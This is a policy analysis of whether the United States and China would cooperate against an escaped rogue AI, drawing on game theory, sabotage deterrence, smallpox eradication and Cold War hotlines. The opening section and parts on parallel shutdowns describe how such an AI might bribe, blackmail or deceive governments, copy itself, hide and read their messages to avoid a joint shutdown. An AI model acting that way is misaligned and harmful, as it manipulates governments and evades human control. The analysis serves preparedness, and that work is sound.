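A rogue AI, unlike a virus or a hole in the ozone layer, might offer one country a private deal. A passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* describes ways a highly intelligent AI could seize control, including manipulating world leaders through "blackmail, or the promise of future power". The passage calls these possibilities speculative.

The AI could offer Beijing a list of flaws in American weapons software if China left the servers in Guizhou alone, and offer Washington a similar list for Chinese weapons. Or it could tell each government that the other had already accepted. In the stag hunt, a bribe raises the payoff for holding back. A rumour of a bribe makes each government think the other is less likely to join, so the AI might prevent a joint shutdown without making a deal.

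Governments have accepted offers from dangerous partners before. Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often side with a threatening power to share in its gains rather than out of fear. Stalin had good reason to distrust Hitler, but he signed a pact with him in 1939 partly to gain territory. A secret protocol gave Stalin a free hand in eastern Poland and most of the Baltic region.

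An AI seeking protection could give a government stolen military secrets in advance, which would be valuable even if the AI couldn't be trusted. Its promises may be worthless, because it would have no reason to keep them once it no longer needed protection, and no court could enforce them. The offer would also suggest weakness, since an AI that could safely ignore both governments would have little reason to bargain with either. A government might therefore accept the secrets while planning to delete the AI's copies later, and could then find that it had waited too long.

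A government could also expose the offer. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, and promised to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted his telegram, and its publication helped turn the American public against Germany. A government that showed its rival an offer from a rogue AI would provide evidence that the AI existed and was working against both of them, as well as some evidence of its own good faith.

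The rival might still wonder whether the message was forged, or whether the government had hidden other offers. Rumours of a deal may therefore be more dangerous than a deal itself, because a government can refuse a bribe but cannot easily prove that it did.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) uses a series of games to study the race to AGI between the United States and China. In the first game, each country makes a single choice, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish the other. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

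This happens because Root sets up the game as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs. In the table above, the "temptation" to sabotage a cooperative rival is 12, the "reward" for mutual cooperation is 10, the "punishment" for mutual sabotage is 4, and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the rival sabotages is 0. Any game with its payoffs in this order has the same result, because each side does better by committing sabotage whether or not its rival cooperates.

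The first result depends on the payoffs being in this order. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes that the race has this form, and Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root's first game shows what follows if each country would rather sabotage a cooperative rival than cooperate with it, but it can't show that countries have this preference.

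One version of Root's game adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible and which could upset the military balance. Another lets the countries play repeatedly, and a third allows pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate. A player who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason not to cheat, and Kluth credits this effect with stabilising the Cold War. The model in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* suggests one reason the effect might fail in the AI race. RAND explains that the threat of later punishment loses its force when both sides think AGI is close, because little time is left to punish anyone. A rogue AI emergency that lasted a few days would have the same problem.

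In the last version, Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment (AI with aims that its makers didn't intend). These risks could lead the countries to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading. Abraham and colleagues get a similar result from a simpler game, in which each country chooses whether to develop AGI faster but less safely. If the countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

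Root's pessimistic model is compatible with the optimists' argument that a large enough common danger can change what each side wants. But the cooperation it allows is to prevent the spread of AGI. Two governments could agree on that and still fail to act together against a system that had escaped.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could make the world safer. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, each country has a strong reason to stop its rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to gain dominance or lose control of it.

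The means of doing so range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of these attacks to discourage both countries from racing. They want governments to make this order of escalation clear to each other and their projects more transparent, so that sabotage doesn't turn into war by mistake. They also discuss joint off-switches for AI projects.

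States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It points out that mutual deterrence would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was building. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder, which might leave countries with only the more violent options. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

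Delaney tries to estimate how likely the threat is to work. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he thinks it about 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would set American AI development back by at least six months, and if they did, about 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat would work. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would change the result considerably.

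If MAIM did take hold, it would help a joint response in some ways. Each government would already be watching the other's most advanced projects, so it might notice an escape early. It would also know where the important data centres were, and joint off-switches would be useful if the rogue system still depended on those centres. Both governments would already have accepted that loss of control in one country is a legitimate concern of the other, which they might otherwise spend days arguing about.

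But the arrangement gives a country a strong reason to hide an accident. Under MAIM, a rival's loss of control is one of the grounds for attacking its AI projects. If Washington told Beijing that an American system had escaped, China would have grounds to attack and might bomb the data centre where American engineers were trying to understand what had gone wrong. Once copies of the system had spread, destroying the original project would do little to stop them.

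Sabotage would also make early signs of an AI threat harder to read. If two countries routinely interfered with each other's AI projects, officials would tend to blame an unexplained failure on the rival, even if the AI had caused it. Each government would also be reluctant to help the other, because helping would reveal its hidden access to the other's systems. Delaney mentions that supporters of MAIM might want data centres to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could monitor them and cyberattacks would work. Weaker security might also make it easier for an AI to escape.

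This logic would probably hinder a joint response in the first days, when early warning is most valuable. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing that if one promptly reported a loss of control, the other would not sabotage it while it tried to contain the system. Each would then have to trust the other not to report a false accident to protect a project it did not intend to stop.

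## The view that cooperation would be limited and must be prepared

Some analysts agree with the pessimists that the United States and China would go on distrusting each other in an emergency, but expect them to cooperate a little. They think each government would warn the other about a rogue AI and isolate infected systems on its own territory, but that the two would rarely share methods and almost never operate together. Even this limited cooperation, in their view, would happen only if officials on both sides already had contacts and procedures.

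On the earlier scale, limited cooperation means warnings (level 2), simultaneous shutdowns (level 4), and only as much technical evidence (level 3) as the shutdowns require. The view would be wrong if rivals improvised a joint operation without preparation, or if they had a working hotline and agreed procedures and still kept quiet.

Most people who hold this view write about safety work in peacetime, so applying their arguments to an escaped system takes some care.

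### Why rivals would do anything at all

*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, a 2025 RAND paper by Michael Chase and William Marcellino, argues that neither country could manage the dangers of AGI alone. These dangers include crises set off by autonomous agents and malicious groups developing new weapons of mass destruction. Chase and Marcellino expect the prospect of AGI to heighten tensions and perhaps make war more likely, but conclude that cooperation is possible and even essential. RAND's summary of the paper, *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), adds that diplomats should start laying the foundations for cooperation now.

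Vermeer's doubts about unilateral American action support this argument, but they don't show that the two countries would act together. In the stag hunt, for example, neither hunter can catch the stag alone, but both may still choose to hunt hares.

Bucknall and colleagues give some reasons why rivals have worked together on strategic technology. Some dangers cross borders, which is why the United States and China agreed to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. Rivals may also want to avoid surprising each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Rivals also share projects that are too expensive for one country, such as the International Space Station.

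A rogue AI would cross borders and could easily cause military surprises, so the reasons for the money-laundering agreements and Open Skies apply to it fairly well. The space station is a less useful comparison because its partners had years to work out who would do what.

### What they would share and what they would keep back

A government might still refuse to cooperate because of the risks Bucknall and colleagues name, such as helping a rival improve its AI, exposing secrets and letting a partner plant a backdoor. The secrets need not be about AI. For example, two countries studying how an AI might attack their infrastructure would each have to describe that infrastructure to the other.

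Safety and capability are hard to separate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers could train an AI to help with cyberattacks by using a test meant to detect that ability. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models partly to check that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that made models more efficient but no safer.

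With these risks in mind, Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical work and judge verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification means checking a claim that somebody has made. Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model, for instance, probably won't make anyone's models more capable. It might still leak secrets, because an inspector in a data centre could notice how the owners protect it. A partner might also build a flaw into the checking tools so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

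Protocols are written procedures that mostly record what both sides already know. Neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them, although governments sometimes bend international standards to suit their own companies. Infrastructure is riskier because a partner could tamper with shared computers or use them for something harmful. Evaluations are awkward because some techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance, such as telling it to "think step by step", also make models better at many tasks.

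Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning and did not test them on real joint projects. They also did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, and they don't say that rivals should avoid the harder ones.

The protocols would help against a rogue AI because they could include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who must be told of one. Verification might help each country check that the other had disconnected its data centres. But finding copies of the AI would require more sensitive knowledge about how that system behaves.

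Christina Knight and Scott Singer, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), want the two countries to discuss methods of looking for dangers, but not their findings or the inner workings of their models. Sheehan, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

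Knight and Singer's rule suits peacetime better than an emergency. General advice on searching a network would be of little use to Chinese engineers if an American company already knew how this AI disguised itself. Sheehan's test is easier to apply in an emergency, because a government could ask how much sharing a clue would help to find the AI and how much it would help the rival afterwards. Officials would have to answer within hours, and if they had never discussed the question before, they would probably choose secrecy.

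### How much the two governments already agree on

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between the two countries in documents written for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and papers released with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for a foreign audience. Researchers read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then separately graded the overlap between the countries in each case as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how consistent the sorting was.

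They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users knowing too little about the AI they use. The overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and several others, and weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about what to do. Both favoured bringing companies, academics and officials together and using AI to improve safety. Their overlap was moderate on testing models and weak on risk assessments, liability and the disclosure of information.

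AI that copies itself or evades human control is the most important topic here, and one of the less settled. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about it, but far more discussion in the United States. Even where both countries named the same danger, they could mean different things. One Chinese testing body put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while the American documents covered whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon.

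The study also describes the situation in early 2024, and its American half relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later rescinded. China has since moved closer to the American concern. Knight and Singer report that an official Chinese framework of September 2025 warned of AI replicating itself beyond human control. The United States has moved the other way, at least in its language. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay in China Focus, argues that renaming "safety" institutes as "security" ones replaced the idea of a shared danger with one of competitive advantage. It says the two governments are further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade.

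Similar documents would not be enough in any case. A RAND model of the race to AGI suggests that countries will keep speeding up until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each side knows the dangers and knows that the other does too. A Chinese framework that no American official has read would not create that common knowledge.

### Acting in parallel

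Parallel action combines a warning with a simultaneous shutdown, in which each state isolates only the systems on its own territory. For example, Washington could tell Beijing that it will cut off certain data centres at 18:00 Greenwich time, that its forces are not preparing to attack, and that copies of the AI keep an unusual kind of network connection open. Beijing's engineers could check the last claim themselves by looking for such connections on Chinese servers. If they found any, China could isolate those servers at 18:00 too.

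The two governments would need to act at the same time, because an AI that lost its American copies first would be warned and could move the Chinese ones. It would also be warned if it could read the message between them, so they would need a communication channel it couldn't access.

Sheehan uses the phrase "AI safety in parallel" for a slower process in which each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a precedent in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. When Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither made his affirmation conditional on the other's agreement. Their diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

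A shutdown is harder, because it may be worthless if the other country does nothing. In the first stag hunt, a government that joined alone got 0, so joining was better only if the other was more than 50 per cent likely to join. Let *s* be the payoff for joining alone, and *p* again the probability that the other joins. With the other numbers unchanged, joining is worth 10*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) on average, against 4 + 2*p* for holding back. If *s* is below 4, joining is better when *p* is more than (4 − *s*)/(8 − *s*). If *s* is 3, for example, *p* only has to be above 20 per cent. If *s* is above 4, a government should disconnect whatever it expects its rival to do.

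So parallel action needs little trust when isolating a system protects the country that does it. Removing the AI from a hospital's network is worth doing even if China does nothing. Switching off the country's largest data centres for a week might not be worth doing alone, so a government would want good evidence that its rival was doing the same. This reasoning also assumes that neither government minds the other's gains. If a country gained 12 by holding back while its rival joined, as in the pessimists' version, it might still leave the work to its rival.

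### What would have to exist beforehand

The two governments would need more than a telephone line. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise the actions that follow. Otherwise the leaders' endorsement produces only "a channel rather than a process". The Chinese official who received the message about 18:00 would need to know which engineers to call and who could order a data centre offline. Mitre (2025) told Congress in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that the American government should have plans ready for a loss of control.

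The right people also have to take part. In May 2024 the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly foreign policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In an emergency, a similar mismatch could waste the period when containment is easiest.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI since 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. Shared terms would save time in an emergency, although the people who wrote them could not order a shutdown. Sheehan thinks regular talks also let each side judge whether the other understands a risk, even if neither trusts the other's intentions. That might help a government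 decide whether the people receiving its warning would understand it.

Supporters of the middle view disagree about how much to attempt. The analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now and would postpone red lines until the two sides had built some trust. They do suggest that the two sides promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens, which is close to the purpose of the incident channel agreed in September 2026. But Triolo has a point, because red lines would help officials decide when to use that channel.

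### If parallel action is too slow or too narrow

A fast or widespread AI might require much closer cooperation than this. If it could copy itself to new servers in minutes, a shutdown agreed for that evening would come too late. If it kept changing its behaviour, a single description of the traces it leaves would soon be out of date. Engineers in both countries would then have to exchange findings continuously, which is close to running a joint operation.

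Copies might also run in countries outside the arrangement. Suppose the AI had reached 20 countries and each had a 95 per cent chance of removing every copy on its territory. If these chances were independent, the probability that all 20 would succeed is about 36 per cent. One surviving copy could start the spread again. A channel between Washington and Beijing would do little to help a country with few engineers of its own. The international network of AI safety institutes launched in 2024 did not include China among its first members.

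Governments could save time by deciding beforehand what their officials may do without further permission, but this has its own dangers. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a different set of RAND exercises, about a race to build AGI. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. People in a hurry might bypass a protocol with China just as readily.

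Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach may be insufficient and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. This advice is reasonable for a technology that develops over years, but less reassuring for an emergency that lasts days. Parallel action is most plausible against a system still confined to a few known networks, or one that spreads slowly enough for officials to keep up.

### Where the three views disagree

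The three views differ on four points, and each point calls for a different kind of evidence. Official statements, crisis exercises, and technical evidence on whether investigators could tell a rogue AI from an enemy attack all bear on whether both governments would see the threat as shared. The best evidence on whether one country could profit from the other's harm comes from dangers that affected rivals unequally, as smallpox did. Researchers can use game theory to work out what follows from a set of payoffs, but they have to estimate the payoffs some other way.

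Past work on nuclear security and terrorism warnings can indicate how much secret information a state would expose by helping a rival, because officials had to decide what to reveal. Technical studies, such as the one by Bucknall and colleagues, are also relevant. The easiest point to check is which channels and procedures for cooperation exist, and whether governments used earlier ones under pressure.

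| Point of disagreement | A common threat would unite rivals | Rivalry would stall them | Cooperation would be limited and must be prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would both governments recognise the threat as shared? | Yes, since it would endanger both | Perhaps, but each might fear the other more | More likely if their experts had already discussed the warning signs |
| Could one profit from the other's harm? | Not for long | Yes, so it might hold back | Yes, so each would mainly do what protects itself |
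| How much secret information would helping expose? | Little compared with what is at stake | Enough to deter help | Little for a warning, much more for shared methods |
| Would the machinery exist before the crisis? | Fear would make governments build it quickly | Probably not, or they would not trust it | Only if they built it in peacetime |

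## Smallpox eradication during the Cold War

Smallpox eradication is one of the best historical examples for people who think a common threat would unite rivals. Smallpox was a contagious virus that often killed a fifth or more of the people who caught it, and *40 Years without Smallpox* puts its death toll in the twentieth century at 300 million. Between 1958 and 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate it while preparing for nuclear war with each other. But during some of those years, the Soviet military was apparently also turning the virus into a weapon.

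### Zhdanov's proposal and the slow first years

The Soviet Union took no active part in the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, from 1948 to 1957. At a 1958 meeting of WHO's governing assembly in Minneapolis, Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide within ten years. He tactfully began by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who had predicted in 1806 that people would one day know of smallpox only from history.

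The Soviet Union also had a selfish reason for the proposal. It had stopped smallpox from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers kept bringing the disease in from Afghanistan and Iran. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's 1988 official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, reports 537 resulting cases between 1950 and 1957. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, even countries without it had to keep vaccinating.

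The Soviet government offered WHO 25 million doses of vaccine, and Cuba offered 2 million. In 1959 WHO's assembly voted unanimously for eradication but provided very little money. WHO estimated that 977 million people lived in affected areas and that vaccinating them all would cost about $98 million. Its smallpox budget for 1960 was less than $200,000. Until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer working on eradication at headquarters and four or five in the field.

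The official history may still give these years too little credit, because one of its authors, the American doctor D. A. Henderson, led the later, more successful phase. *Re-assessing the Foundations* points out that WHO's assembly had made smallpox a priority in 1948 and that its regional organisation for the Americas voted in 1950 to start eradicating the disease.

### The intensified programme

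In 1967 there were 10 to 15 million smallpox cases and perhaps 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year. The assembly had agreed in 1966, by a very narrow margin, to spend $2.4 million on the first year of an intensified programme, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history. Henderson recalled in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that WHO's own director-general doubted any disease could be eradicated. President Lyndon Johnson supported work in West and Central Africa, and WHO asked for an American to direct the global programme. Henderson, who worked at the US government's Communicable Disease Center, got the job.

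The original plan was to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population in affected countries. Teams in Africa then found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought, so they could stop an outbreak by finding it early. They searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, a method known as ring vaccination. Mass vaccination continued alongside ring vaccination. Zhdanov's 1958 report had recommended a similar method, based on the practice of the English city of Leicester, but the assembly left the recommendation out of its resolution.

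Seventeen of 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox within two years. Progress elsewhere was less steady. Refugees returning to Bangladesh after its war of independence brought the disease back in 1972, and transmission there did not stop again until 1975. The last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977. After further searches and checks, the World Health Assembly declared in May 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated.

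Both superpowers wanted smallpox eradicated and could easily have paid for the whole campaign, but they did not fund it generously, and it was almost always short of money. From 1967 to 1979 it cost about $98 million in international money and perhaps $200 million from the affected countries. In 1968 the United States alone had spent about $150 million on protecting itself from smallpox, mostly on vaccination. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox in the world was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote in a memorandum that he had no money to continue the programme there beyond April or May (quoted in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*).

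### Why it survived the Cold War

The campaign continued through the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war. When the last natural case occurred in Somalia, the country was at war with Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union was switching its support from Somalia to Ethiopia.

It helped that WHO acted as an intermediary between the rivals. Henderson could complain about Soviet vaccine as an international official, so the American government did not have to accuse the Soviet government of supplying bad vaccine. He could also cite a condition that a WHO official had added when WHO accepted the first Soviet and Cuban gifts in 1958, which required donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. Henderson's staff later applied it to every vaccine used in WHO-supported programmes. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016)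 Smallpox Eradication*, Zhdanov ate at Henderson's home and invited him to Moscow to discuss the poor vaccine and the recruitment of staff.

The superpowers also divided the work. The United States provided almost all the international help for western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent large amounts of vaccine to several Asian countries and some African ones. WHO covered remaining needs, such as petrol and vehicle repairs, which American policy did not allow spending on.

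This division meant that neither superpower had to trust the other very much. If the Soviet Union had stopped sending vaccine to Asia, the American work would still have saved lives in Africa. Neither government could have eradicated smallpox everywhere by itself, but either would have achieved something by acting alone, whereas a government that joined a shutdown alone in the stag hunt got nothing.

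The campaign required countries to share few secrets. They had to share case numbers, vaccine production methods and advice on using a new two-pronged needle, none of which would have helped anyone win a war. Some of Zhdanov's former trainees worked for WHO on the campaign, so the cooperation reached the highest level of joint response, operating together. But they worked mostly in third countries. Neither superpower had endemic smallpox, so neither had to let the other's doctors search its towns.

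Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected the other to gain a military advantage by contributing to eradication. Smallpox mainly harmed poorer countries, so neither superpower could gain much by letting the other suffer. The virus also could not make a private deal with one superpower or retaliate against the other for sending vaccine.

### The Soviet weapons programme and the Aralsk outbreak

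The virus itself had military value. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a much larger one, according to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued for some 20 years in violation of the international ban the Soviet Union had signed in 1972. The evidence about smallpox is weaker. Much of it comes from two scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Alibek, who had been a senior manager in the programme, said that a military institute near Moscow had begun working on viral weapons, including smallpox, in the 1960s. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* also reports his claim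 that the Soviet Union made tons of weaponised virus. Accounts differ about when the smallpox work began, and *Progression of Pathogenic Events in Cynomolgus Macaques Infected with Variola Virus* dates it to after eradication.

A 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, is one piece of evidence for the earlier date. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) contains a translation of the secret Soviet medical report on it. The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher just back from a voyage on a research ship. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill about two weeks later, and a doctor diagnosed his rash as hives. Doctors recognised smallpox only in late September, about six weeks after the researcher fell ill. Ten people caught the disease, and three of them, a young woman and two babies, died.

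The authorities vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all transport into and out of the city. They did not tell WHO, although international rules required it, and American intelligence apparently never noticed.

The outbreak and the concealment are well documented, but the cause is less certain. The ship had passed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, estimated that the ship was south of the island on about 30 July, and the wind there usually blew from the north. Smallpox symptoms typically appear about 13 days after infection, which fits the researcher's recollection that she fell ill on 11 or 12 August. The Soviet report said she had fallen ill on 6 August and had probably caught smallpox ashore, but she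 told Zelicoff that women had not been allowed to leave the ship.

In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test on the island had caused the outbreak. He said the test had used 400 grams of the preparation, and that the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had ordered him not to say another word about it. Burgasov had been in a position to know and was not a defector. But he wrongly said that all the patients had died, and he was notorious for blaming contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak that came from a weapons laboratory.

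A traveller might instead have brought smallpox from Afghanistan, although no cases are known along the way. Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial, but a test is still the most likely explanation, because it accounts for the timing and Burgasov had little reason to invent it. Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain partly resisted the vaccine is much weaker, because his comparison with infections in Pakistan depended on three cases among 25 vaccinated contacts in Aralsk.

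The Soviet Union was probably developing smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it. Its support for eradication may still have been sincere, since it had suffered from imported cases itself, and the vaccine it donated worked regardless of the weapons program. Soviet health officials and weapons scientists had different aims and could both achieve them.

### How much of this applies to a rogue AI

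The smallpox campaign had years to recover from failure. It achieved little for most of its first eight years, then got a new budget, a new director and a better method. Governments facing a rogue AI might have only days or weeks, too little time to wait for the next annual meeting to correct a bad plan, or to spend three years removing the AI from a country it had returned to.

The Aralsk outbreak is closer to such an emergency than the eradication campaign was. An accident, probably in a secret state programme, endangered other countries, and officials had to act quickly. They contained the outbreak and told nobody abroad. If a rogue AI escaped from a military laboratory, the government responsible would have much the same reasons for silence. One case can't show that governments always behave like this, and the Soviet authorities managed without foreign help. But they could easily have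 failed, and neighbouring countries would then have lost weeks to prepare.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to identify, because its rash was distinctive and people without symptoms did not spread it. It had no animal host, and a single heat-resistant vaccine gave long protection. *Lessons and Benefits* warns that the campaign "cannot serve as a template" even for eradicating other diseases. A rogue AI might disguise itself, and investigators might blame a hostile government for its actions, which was rarely a concern when smallpox broke out in a village. Even smallpox took the doctors in Aralsk weeks to identify, because they had no reason to expect it.

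The method of certifying eradication is more useful, at least once the worst of the emergency has passed. WHO sent international commissions, which included sceptical scientists, to 63 countries at least two years after each country's last known case. In 1974 Indonesia told its commission that it could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone about smallpox. Most countries followed this example. After a rogue AI had apparently been destroyed, governments would want outsiders to check that no copies remained before reconnecting everything. *Lessons and Benefits* suggests using independent scientists of different nationalities, working under an international organisation, for other problems where countries doubt one another's reports.

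But the United States and China would be asking each other for much more access than Indonesia gave. The commissions could certify that the disease had gone by looking for sick people and examining health records, without inspecting military laboratories for secret stocks of the virus. An inspector looking for copies of an AI would have to examine data centres and perhaps military computers, and could easily miss a dormant copy on a disconnected disk.

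The most worrying similarity is that both smallpox and a rogue AI could have military value. Once smallpox was gone, countries stopped vaccinating, so each new generation grew up without protection and any remaining virus became more dangerous as a weapon. The United States and Russia still hold official stocks in two laboratories. Likewise, if one state secretly kept a copy of a rogue AI, that copy might become more valuable the more thoroughly other countries removed theirs.

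## Crisis hotlines and accident warnings

Governments build hotlines for emergencies that last hours or days, while the smallpox campaign had years to succeed. Rivals' use of hotlines is therefore better evidence of whether one would warn the other about a rogue AI (level 2). The United States and the Soviet Union used theirs at several dangerous moments, but Chinese officials have refused American calls when the Americans most wanted to talk.

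### The Moscow-Washington hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain largely by letter. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy translated and cabled it, and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours later. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev made a tougher demand over Moscow radio.

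Khrushchev's messages contradicted each other because he had raised his demands, not because of the delay. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy explains that Khrushchev did this after waking up to find that the Americans had not invaded Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which message to believe. On 28 October Khrushchev announced by radio that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy replied without waiting for the official text, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

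The Cuban missile crisis revived a proposal for a direct link between Washington and Moscow. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June 1962, but talks stalled until the crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2024) describes the American working paper that restarted the talks that December, which stressed how easily each side could misread the other.

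The two governments signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces its text. Each promised to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link was a telegraph circuit with a radio circuit as backup, and had no red telephone. Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington in English, so each had to supply the other with teleprinters. According to Simon and Simon, the governments chose text because leaders on the telephone might speak hastily, lose their tempers or be mistranslated.

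American operators tested the link on even hours and Soviet operators on odd hours. They sent passages from literature and encyclopaedias to avoid anything that might look like a political message.

### What the hotline did in June 1967

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt, a Soviet ally. Over six days, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages. The Americans also re-sent a diplomatic telegram over the hotline.

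After four years of hourly tests, the hotline's equipment was better prepared than the people using it. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. When the defence secretary learned this, he had the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack later that week. The American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message accordingly went to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

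The line was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. American aircraft flew towards the ship, and Soviet forces watching them might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and why the aircraft were there. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that this was "the purpose for which it was invented" (testimony reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*).

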